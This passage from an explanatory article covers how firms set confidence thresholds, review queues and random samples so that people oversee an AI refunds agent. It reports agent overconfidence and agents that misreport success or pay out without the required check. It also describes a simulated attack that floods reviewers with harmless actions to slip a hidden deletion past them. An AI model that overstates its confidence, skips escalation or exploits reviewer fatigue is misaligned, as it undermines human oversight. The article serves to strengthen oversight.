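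All these methods work better for a single answer than for a job with many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 90% of the time. A refunds agent that opens the wrong order at the start may then handle that order perfectly, with high confidence at every later step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that the score should therefore predict whether the whole task will succeed, not whether the current step is correct.

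Hathidara trained a small model to do this in three simulated settings, including an online shop. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The agent's stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.58 before training and between 0.68 and 0.85 afterwards. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output beat the trained agent in two of the three settings, presumably because long runs tend to be the ones going badly. A refunds firm could easily use the same clue, for example by having a person check a refund that took thirty steps when eight is normal.

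As early as the first step, the trained agent's confidence separated tasks it would fail from tasks it would complete. It was less good at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. A score like that would help the refunds firm spot difficult kinds of refund, but not an ordinary refund that the agent happened to get wrong.

### Testing a score on reviewed cases

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that of the cases scored 80%, 80% are right. To test this, a firm takes cases that people have already reviewed, sorts them into bands by score, and compares each band's average score with the share of its cases that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

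calibration error = sum over all bands of (band's share of cases) × (gap between average score and share right)

Suppose the invented refunds firm does this for a week of full review, with reviewers who catch every error.

| Score | Cases | Average score | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 200 | 70% | 20 | 90% |
| 80% to 90% | 800 | 86% | 30 | 96.3% |
| 90% to 97% | 3,000 | 95% | 30 | 99% |
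| 97% and above | 6,000 | 99.9% | 20 | 99.7% |

The calibration error is low, at about 2.6 percentage points, but a firm that looks only at this figure will miss the one band where the score is dangerously wrong. Almost all of the error comes from the lower three bands, where the agent is right more often than its scores imply, which only leads to some unnecessary reviews. The top band adds just 0.14 points, but its average score of 99.9% implies about 6 errors in 6,000 cases, and there were 20, including both severe ones.

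The test needs many cases in the top band. With 300 cases there, the firm would expect one error and could easily see none, so it could not tell 99.7% accuracy from 99.9%. Reviewers' mistakes also distort the result. If they caught only 60% of the errors, the firm would count 12 in the top band instead of 20.

To be useful for routing, a score has to rank wrong cases below right ones as well as being calibrated. The refunds agent is right 99% of the time, so a score of 99% on every case would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't identify any doubtful refunds. The invented firm's score has an AUROC of about 0.77. The 10% of cases with the lowest scores go to people and include half the errors, whereas a random 10% would include about a tenth.

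### What moving the threshold changes

A higher threshold sends more cases to people and leaves fewer errors among the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes this trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among automated cases against the share of cases automated. In that literature, "coverage" means the share the machine handles, the opposite of review coverage. Four points on the invented firm's curve follow.

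| Threshold | Cases sent to people | Errors among them | Errors let through | Error rate of automated cases | Weekly review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 20 | 80 | 0.82% | $400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.56% | $2,000 |
| 97% | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 0.33% | $8,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | None automated | $20,000 |

Sending each additional error to a reviewer costs more as the confidence threshold rises. At 80%, the first 20 errors cost $20 each. Raising the threshold to 90% sends 30 more to review at about $53 each, and raising it to 97% sends another 30 at $200 each. The last 20 require full review and cost $600 each. They include both severe errors, which scored above 97%.

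The score's ranking determines how much review a target requires. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that any method has to hold back. If *μ* is the agent's overall error rate and *α* the target rate for automated cases, that share is

(*μ* − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*)

To cut the refunds agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the firm has to send at least 0.5% of cases, or about 50 a week, to people for review. That minimum is enough only if the confidence score is perfect and ranks every wrong refund below all the correct ones. With its actual score, the firm has to send about 2,000 a week if errors are spread evenly through the 90% to 97% band.

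### Choosing a threshold by cost

The oldest method is Chow's rule, named after the engineer who published it in its standard form in 1970. A firm applies it in three steps:

1. Divide the cost of a review by the cost of an escaped error.
2. For each case, take the probability that the agent is wrong, which is 100% minus a calibrated score.
3. Send the case to a person if that probability is higher than the ratio.

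Confidence scores let the firm apply the break-even rule to one case at a time. The ratio for a $50 error is 4%, so the firm reviews every case that scores below 96%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off the probability falls on, not its exact value.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, considers the rule inappropriate when a firm has to estimate them from data, as firms always do with AI agents. The refunds firm would review too many cases when an error costs $50 and too few when it costs $1,000. At $50, it would review many of the cases that score between 90% and 97%, although only 1% of them are wrong. At $1,000, the rule calls for review when the chance of error is above 0.2%. Most cases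 in the top band have scores that imply a lower chance than that, so the firm would let them through. Their actual error rate is 0.33%, which makes them worth reviewing.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid both costs and calibrated probabilities. The firm chooses the highest error rate it will accept among automated cases, and the chance it will accept of exceeding that rate, say 5%. The score only has to rank cases. Their method then works as follows:

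1. Collect cases with known outcomes and sort them by score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which seeing so few errors would still be reasonably likely.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to automate more cases. If not, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, until the search has narrowed to one threshold.

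Each extra attempt raises the chance that a bad threshold will look good by luck, so the method divides the 5% by the number of attempts, which is 14 for 10,000 cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a model that sorted small photographs into ten categories and was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They asked for an error rate below 1%, with a 0.1% chance of missing that target. The method kept 79% of the test images, and 0.92% of those were wrong. This was an easy case because the photographs came from one fixed collection, so the new images looked like the old ones.

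At the 90% threshold, 50 of the refunds firm's 9,000 automated cases are wrong, or 0.56%, but after allowing for chance the firm can guarantee only that the error rate is below about 0.8%. If it had 1,000 reviewed cases instead of 10,000, with 5 errors among the 900 above the threshold, that limit would be about 1.6%, which is higher than the 1% error rate it would get by automating everything.

### Conformal thresholds

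Conformal methods use reviewed cases in a similar way but make a different promise. In the version that *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes, a firm with *n* reviewed cases and a target error rate *α* takes these steps:

1. Multiply *n* + 1 by *α* and round down to get *j*.
2. Set the threshold as low as possible while letting through no more than *j* − 1 of the wrong cases.
3. Automate new cases that score above it.

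With 300 cases and a target of 6.5%, *j* is 19. At most 18 wrong cases may pass, one fewer than *j*, because the next, unseen case might also be wrong. The expected error rate is then at most 19 ÷ 301, or 6.3%.

If the refunds firm sets a target of 0.5% with its 10,000 cases, *j* is 50 and at most 49 wrong cases may pass. Its 90% threshold lets 50 through, so it has to raise the threshold slightly. With fewer than 199 reviewed cases, *j* would be zero and every case would go to a person. That meets the target, but *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) notes that a rule that sends every case to a human may be safe without being useful.

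The 0.5% counts wrong automated cases as a share of all cases, including those that people review, so the error rate among automated cases alone can be higher. The promise is also an average over many possible sets of reviewed cases, so a firm that happens to draw an unusually clean set will have a higher error rate. *Learn then Test* (2021) offers a stricter alternative. It tests each candidate threshold and keeps only those where the error rate among automated cases could not plausibly exceed the target. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, it keeps that rate within the target with a chosen probability.

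Several researchers have adapted conformal methods to agents. *ToolChain-CRC* sets its threshold on completed runs, so the score covers the whole task. If a new run crosses the threshold, the agent can look up information again or use a safer tool before the case goes to a person. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each type of field in an agent's request to another program. A firm handling refunds could set a stricter threshold for the account that receives the money than for the note to the customer.

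None of this solves the shortage of severe errors. To promise that fewer than 1 case in 10,000 is a severe error that gets through without review, the refunds firm would have to set the threshold above the scores of both its severe cases. That would send more than 4,000 cases a week to people, based on only two refunds.

### How well agents judge their own work

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that they averaged 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When asked to guess when people would die, the models averaged 34% confidence on the hardest questions, where the true chance of success was under 10%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones are overconfident too. *From Self-Confidence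 to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on questions about images.

Agents that carry out long tasks do worse. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then checked each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

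| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A firm can correct the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates, and cut the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, which was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.58). A firm that sent the lowest-scoring 10% of cases to people would therefore find little more than 10% of the errors.

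Looking at the finished work may even have made the estimates worse. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before any work began, although the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. In one case, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible-looking change, the same model put the chance at 82%, and the change failed. Estimates made during the work were no more useful, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. It fell as the task went on in 71% of the GPT model's runs and 97% of Claude's.

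Asking the model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed changes that still got a score of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%, but the cost of each check rose from 23 cents to 52.

The tasks were far harder than refunds, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The pattern that Michael and colleagues found suggests that on easy work, such as refunds, an agent's scores might be too low on average. But the firm needs to know how well the scores would rank the few wrong refunds below the correct ones, and the pattern doesn't show that. The invented firm's AUROC of 0.77 is well above anything Kaddour and colleagues measured, so a real firm should not expect its threshold to catch half the errors until it has checked.

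### Agents that stop to ask

Some agents escalate to people on their own. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

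Many of these stops did not come from doubt about whether the work was right. In 35%, the agent was offering a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Only 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval.

More recent evidence suggests that agents often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often left out something they wanted. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

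Agents ask more often when told to, but not always. When a user wanted to review an action first, the agents asked in 78% of runs, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. If the refunds firm tells its agent to check with a person before paying more than $1,000, it should expect some larger payments to go out unchecked unless the payment system enforces the rule.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that coding agents' results often levelled off or got worse as they asked more, and trained a model that matched GPT-5's performance with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. It proposes writing programs based on the different possible answers and asking only if the programs behave differently. A refunds agent could similarly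 work out the decision for each possible answer, and skip asking whether the customer wore a jacket if it is refundable either way.

### Confident errors and thresholds that go stale

Wherever a firm sets its threshold, it will miss errors that the agent makes confidently. A wrong refund gets a high score when the model detects nothing unusual in the case, such as when a forged receipt looks real or the firm's instructions contain an outdated policy. These errors can be numerous because the agent repeats them in every similar case. To find them, the firm needs a check that doesn't depend on the score, like a review of all refunds above a set amount or of a random sample.

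A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. Sheng and Lu studied "negative flips", cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong, in small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of 500 short programming problems, each update broke between 17 and 40 correct answers. The new model's confidence predicted these flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the two models' probabilities more often added useful information. No signal worked best for every update, so a firm can't assume that its old score will flag the new model's mistakes.

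The scores can also shift when the model is updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that grade essays, and each new version marked more harshly or more leniently than the old one. If a new refunds model gives every case a score two points higher, refunds that used to score 89% will skip review although the agent is no more accurate. Before switching, the firm should run a stored set of reviewed cases through the new version, then reset the threshold. It should also specify the exact version it uses, because a hosted service may otherwise replace the model without notice.

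A threshold set for one task often doesn't suit another either. *BAS* (2026) found that leading models' confidence was reliable on multiple-choice medical questions but that the same models could be severely overconfident on harder tests. Moving a threshold from an easy task to a hard one is therefore riskier than the reverse. If the refunds firm used its 90% threshold for an agent that answers legal complaints, far more than 0.56% of the automated replies could be wrong. The statistical guarantees wouldn't help, since they hold only when new cases resemble the ones the firm used to set the threshold.

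*Agentic Confidence Calibration* reports the more optimistic finding that its trained predictor works on new tasks without retraining. A firm can check this on its own new task before automating anything, by comparing the predictor's scores with reviewers' verdicts while people still review every case.

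## Matching escalations to what reviewers can handle

A confidence threshold determines how much work reviewers get, which affects how well they do it. In the invented refunds example, the 90% threshold sends 1,000 cases a week to people, which takes 50 hours at 3 minutes each. If the firm raises the threshold until 2,000 cases arrive, reviewing them at that pace takes 100 hours. If its two reviewers have only 72 hours a week between them for escalated cases, they must either cut their time to about 2.2 minutes per case or keep taking 3 minutes and have 560 cases left at the end of the week.

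If the reviewers hurry, the firm may stop fewer errors than before. The extra 1,000 cases come from the 90% to 97% band, where only about 1% are wrong, so reviewers now see 60 errors a week instead of 50. If they used to catch 60% of errors, they stopped 30 a week, and they now have to catch half to stop as many. They have less time per case, and errors are rarer in the queue (3% of cases, down from 5%), which makes them easier to miss.

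Escalations probably also take longer than 3 minutes each, because that figure is an average over all refunds and the doubtful ones should be harder. At 5 minutes each, even the original 1,000 cases would need 83 hours of review.

### Why queues grow so fast

If the reviewers don't hurry, the backlog grows by 28 hours of work a week. After ten weeks it is 280 hours, and a new case waits nearly four weeks. Going back to the 90% threshold would free only 22 hours a week, so catching up would take about thirteen weeks.

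Queues also form when reviewers have enough hours on paper, because cases arrive irregularly and a reviewer with nothing to do in the morning can't save that time for a rush in the afternoon. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to teams that check AI output:

average wait = (load ÷ (1 − load)) × ((1 + *v*) ÷ 2) × (average review time ÷ number of reviewers)

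Load is the hours of work that arrive divided by the staff hours available. The term *v* measures how uneven review times are. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, so it is zero if every case takes equally long. As load nears 100%, the denominator of the first fraction nears zero and the wait grows without limit.

For the two refunds reviewers, suppose nine cases in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 12. The average is still 3 minutes, and *v* is 1.

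| Escalations a week | Load | Spare hours a week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 22 | 3 minutes |
| 1,300 | 90% | 7 | 14 minutes |
| 1,400 | 97% | 2 | 53 minutes |
| 1,430 | 99% | 0.5 | 3.6 hours |
| 1,440 or more | 100% or more | None | Keeps growing |

If every case took exactly 3 minutes, these waits would halve, so a few long cases hold up many short ones.

The table assumes that cases arrive independently and at a steady average rate during working hours, which makes the busier rows look better than they would be in practice. If a faulty product brings in 100 extra cases one Monday, or 5 hours of work, the team clears them in little more than a day at 1,000 escalations a week, but needs two and a half weeks at 1,400.

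*SARC (2026)*, a framework for governing AI agents, links reviewer capacity to the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. Oversight is effective only if a reviewer is free when a case arrives, so a firm can test its claim to have a person in the loop by measuring how long escalated cases wait.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how closely a sensible reviewer would check each case. Their answer resembles the break-even rule, except that the cost of a review rises with the queue. Let *θ* be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's attention, including the delay to everyone waiting, *K* the cost of an escaped error, and *κ* a measure of how quickly checking uncovers errors. The reviewer should check a case only if the chance that it is wrong is above

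*θ* ÷ (*κ* × *K*)

When the queue lengthens, the cut-off *θ* rises. The reviewer then passes more cases without looking and spends less time on the rest. In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky cases more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the cut-off from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer became less thorough as more cases deserved attention.

This is a model of rational behaviour, not a measurement of real reviewers, but it suggests that a long queue could make people skim even if they are neither tired nor careless. If so, telling them to concentrate wouldn't help much.

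Errors that reviewers miss can also create extra work later. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, 15% of AI-assisted tasks come back for repair. The refunds agent makes far fewer mistakes. If hurried reviewers missed 6 more errors a week, and each led to a complaint that took 30 minutes to handle, that would add only 3 hours of work a week.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. Turan, an independent researcher, wrote a list of 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to the reviewer.

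The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches a set capacity. After that, its chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the software never escalated it or because the reviewer missed it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second, so the fewest dangerous actions get through when the software escalates some actions but not all.

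| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed decline and that no people took part. The assumed decline is also severe, with the reviewer going from perfect to nearly useless in 40 reviews. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the comparison was between different people and doesn't show the shape of the decline.

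The percentages don't apply to ordinary work either, so a refunds firm has no reason to escalate 64% of its cases. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 77 of the 125 actions were ambiguous or disguised, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. That is why so many dangerous actions pass even at the best setting.

The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. In Turan's simulation, safe actions can use up the reviewer's reliable period before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end of the queue would not affect the earlier reviews, and by Turan's formula escalating every action would be at least as safe as any lower rate. A firm can sort actions this way only if they don't need an immediate answer, as with a morning's refunds.

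Turan also argues that there is often no single right answer about which actions are risky. Three AI personas labelled the same 125 actions, and their agreement was only 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The personas had different attitudes to risk, so it is unsurprising that the "pragmatic" one called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Their disagreement is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree, particularly about refunds, where a written policy settles most cases.

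The simulated attack is perhaps the most useful part of the model for a refunds firm. An attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions, although by 250 the reviewer was equally worn out under both policies. Customers choose when to request refunds, so a fraudster could try the same thing with a flood of odd but legitimate requests.

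### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold considers only whether the agent is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also considers whether the person is likely to be right. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect past cases with a known correct answer, along with what the software and the person each decided.
2. Train a model to estimate, for a new case, the chance that the software is right and the chance that the person is right.
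3. Give the case to whichever is more likely to be right.

Suppose the refunds agent is right about 85% of damaged-item photos and reviewers are right about 70%, while on policy exceptions the agent is right 92% of the time and reviewers 99%. A 90% threshold sends the photos to reviewers and leaves the policy exceptions to the agent. Learning to defer leaves the photos to the agent and sends the exceptions to reviewers, which results in fewer mistakes on both.

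In these methods, a person usually decides the case alone, but a refunds reviewer sees the agent's decision first and may simply agree with it. The firm would therefore need to measure how often reviewers are right after they have seen the agent's decision.

Most versions of learning to defer, in which software decides which cases to hand to a person, assume that the person is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, which drops this assumption. Its decisions depend on the case and on how many cases the person has already handled in the session. Through trial and error in simulation, FALCON learns which cases to hand over while keeping the person's total workload within set limits. It might give a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the software at the end of a long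 session.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, using simulated people whose accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then fell. Averaged over different ways of dividing the work, FALCON was 3 points more accurate than the best alternative on one set and 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate on the others. On the first set, its lead was about 5 points when the simulated person tired quickly but less than 1 point when they stayed accurate. A firm therefore needs to know how fast its reviewers tire before it can tell whether such a system is worth building.

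The paper's "real-world human studies" tested FALCON with a simulated person classifying slides of colon tissue, rather than with real people. Zhang and colleagues based the simulated person's decline on a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. This shows that the system can cope with a decline of a realistic size and shape, but not that it works with tired people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on simulated performance and treats every case as equally tiring.

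The radiologists' decline is much gentler than the one Turan assumed, but it could still matter. If the refunds reviewers' average catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 51%, they would catch 30 or 31 of the 60 errors among 2,000 cases, compared with 30 when the firm escalated 1,000.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks whether the person's recent answers were right, without assuming a fatigue curve. In a test that replayed 200 real image labels from each of three people, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the pattern the system had learned in training, and feedback helped mainly when the person departed from that pattern.

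A refunds firm could get this feedback from planted errors, though slowly. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely sends cases to a tired reviewer won't detect when that reviewer has recovered, so it should still send one occasionally. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers.

The systems from Zhang and colleagues and from Mou and colleagues both give the software any case that a tired reviewer doesn't get. A firm can instead leave a large, doubtful refund for a rested reviewer the next morning.

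### Caps, breaks and a rule for what waits

Simple rules will probably be enough for a firm with two reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load for each level of risk and period of time. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)*, a proposal for institutions that review AI output, instead caps the total time that reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. When more submissions arrive than they can review in that time, the excess becomes a backlog that managers can see.

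The refunds firm could limit each reviewer to 120 escalated cases and 6 hours of review a day. With only one of these caps, a reviewer could still rush, either to clear the queue or to finish the day's quota early. Under both caps, the two reviewers could handle 1,200 cases a week, 200 more than the usual 1,000.

The right cap on escalations depends on when the firm's own reviewers start to miss more errors, which the firm can test by planting 50 errors a week at random points in the day. After twelve weeks it would have about 200 planted errors in each third of the day, just enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%.

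Breaks and rotation may help as much as a lower cap. Mou and colleagues cite a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell during each day, partly recovered after a midday break, and recovered less as the week went on. This suggests mixing reviewing with other work each day instead of giving one person whole days of it. Firms can also batch similar cases, so that a reviewer looks up the returns policy once for twenty refunds, and put the riskiest batch first. Each refund still needs its own decision, to avoid what happened at Cigna, where doctors signed off denials 50 at a time.

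More staff or better tools could let reviewers handle more escalations, but AI help doesn't necessarily reduce their workload. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices (2026)*, developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than those who didn't. They may have adopted it because they were already struggling, so the result doesn't show that the tools don't help.

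When the queue reaches the cap, some cases have to wait or go through without review. The firm should decide which in advance, because otherwise reviewers will skim cases to keep up. *SARC* lists four responses when cases arrive faster than people can review them: add staff, change the rule that triggers escalation, block that kind of action, or refuse by default. Refusing by default makes sense when an agent tries to delete a database. For refunds, it would turn customers down because the firm has too few reviewers, and a law on automated decisions may restrict automatic refusals.

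People can review only a tiny share of what is posted on Facebook, which reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that a fixed threshold sends reviewers too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Their method sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving it to the software outweighs the delay to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts waiting. In simulations, it did better than rules that ignored the queue. They assume that reviewers never tire or make mistakes, so the method also needs a cap.

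The refunds firm could approximate this by adding one cent to the $2 cost of a review for every case waiting. When the queue is empty, the firm reviews a refund that would cost $50 if wrong only if the chance of error is above 4%. With 200 cases waiting, the review costs $4 and the cut-off rises to 8%. For a refund that would cost $1,000 if wrong, the cut-off rises only from 0.2% to 0.4%. On busy days the firm therefore lets more small refunds through but still checks nearly all the large doubtful ones. It should record the small refunds it lets through as unreviewed.

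Cases the firm holds back also need a maximum waiting time, since newer, larger refunds could otherwise keep jumping ahead of them. If a supervisor takes the overflow, the supervisor's hours need a limit too, because *Flow-by-Flow* warns that a second queue will form for the supervisor. The paper's weekly allowance for each verified submitter would also make a flooding attack harder by limiting how many cases one customer could send to reviewers.

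When the queue is short, reviewers have time for the cases that Reid and colleagues suggest they decide from scratch. The refunds firm might hide the agent's decision on 50 ordinary refunds a week, which would take reviewers 2.5 hours.

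## Drawing a random sample of the cases nobody checks

Reviewing only escalated cases gives a misleading estimate of how often an agent is wrong. In the invented refunds example, reviewers who catch every escalated error will report an error rate of 5%, but the rate across all 10,000 cases is 1%. They will also miss the 50 errors above the threshold.

The reported rate also changes when the firm moves its confidence threshold. It would be 10% at a threshold of 80% and 2% at 97%. A manager who raised the threshold from 90% to 97% and saw the rate fall from 5% to 2% could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the agent.

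### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests and call it verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend biopsies only for men whose result is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. A study that counts only the men who had biopsies will overstate the share of cancers the test finds, because nobody looked for the ones it missed.

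The mistake is common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011), one review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that researchers still use. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022) explains that the correction takes the proportions with and without the disease among people who had the definitive test and applies them to people who didn't. If 40 men below the PSA threshold had a biopsy anyway and 2 of them had cancer, researchers would assume that 5% of all the men below the threshold have it. That is reasonable if the 40 are typical, but not if doctors picked them because they had other symptoms.

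The refunds firm can't use this correction, because nobody has reviewed any of the 9,000 cases above its threshold. As far as the firm knows, the agent could have got all of them right or all of them wrong, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. Choi and colleagues give a general formula for these limits. The limits are not a margin of error, and reviewing the escalated cases more carefully would not narrow them.

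### Weighting the sample

The remedy is to have people review a random sample of the 9,000. The firm then gives each reviewed case a weight, which is 1 divided by the case's chance of selection, and adds up the weights of the cases that reviewers find wrong:

estimated errors = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all the wrong cases found

Reviewers see every escalated case, so each of those has a weight of 1. If the firm draws 450 of the 9,000 cases that aren't escalated, each has a one in twenty chance of selection and a weight of 20. The sample contains 2.5 errors on average, which become 50 when multiplied by the weight. Adding the 50 errors among escalated cases gives 100, or 1% of all 10,000 cases. The 450 reviews take 22.5 hours and cost $900 a week.

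A firm that pooled all its reviews without weights would find about 52 errors in 1,450 cases and report a rate of 3.6%, which is still far above the true rate.

The estimate is right on average but unreliable in any one week. Each error in the sample adds 20 to the total, and there is an 8% chance that the sample contains none. The firm would then estimate that the agent makes 50 errors a week, half the real number. The title of the 2008 study of verification bias warns that corrections are inadequate "when there are few false negatives" (sick people whom the test had cleared). The refunds firm has the same problem, because it can expect only two or three high-scoring errors in its sample.

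### When the sample contains few errors

If a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. Let *p* be the error rate. The chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below

3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers find no errors in a week's sample of 450 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.67%, or 60 errors in the 9,000. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 1.1%.

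When the sample does contain errors, the usual textbook formula for a margin of error breaks down. For 2 errors in 450 cases, it gives a range of −0.2% to 1.1%, and an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this. For *x* errors in *n* cases, its 95% limits are

(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x* × (*n* − *x*) ÷ *n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For 2 errors in 450, the Wilson interval is 0.12% to 1.6%. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower limit of 0.05%. The table shows Wilson intervals for what the refunds firm might find in one week.

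| Errors found in 450 cases | Chance of this result | Estimated errors in the 9,000 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0 | 0 to 76 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 4 to 112 |
| 2 | 26% | 40 | 11 to 145 |
| 3 | 22% | 60 | 20 to 175 |
| 4 | 14% | 80 | 31 to 204 |
| 5 | 7% | 100 | 43 to 232 |

All of these ranges include the true number, 50, but they are too wide to guide a decision. The firm shouldn't react if it finds 1 error one week and 4 the next, since an agent that hasn't changed will often produce that difference. If the firm combines twelve weeks of samples and finds 30 errors, the range narrows to between 35 and 71 a week.

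The rarer the errors, the larger the sample has to be.

| True error rate | Cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one error | Cases to estimate the rate to within half its value | Cost of that estimate at $2 a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 290 | $580 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | $3,000 |
| 0.56% (the invented firm's 9,000) | 540 | 2,750 | $5,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,400 | $31,000 |

The precision of the estimated error rate depends mainly on how many errors reviewers find. About 15 errors are enough to estimate the rate to within half its value, and about 100 to within a fifth. Reviewing 450 cases a week, the refunds firm needs about six weeks, or 2,750 reviews, to find 15. A firm whose agent handles a million cases a week with the same error rate would need the same number of reviews, so the share of cases that need review shrinks as an agent's workload grows.

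### Sampling by strata

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. Suppose 200 of the 9,000 refunds are for customers who write in Portuguese. A 5% sample would contain about 10 of them, and even if the agent got all 10 right, it could still be getting a quarter of that group wrong.

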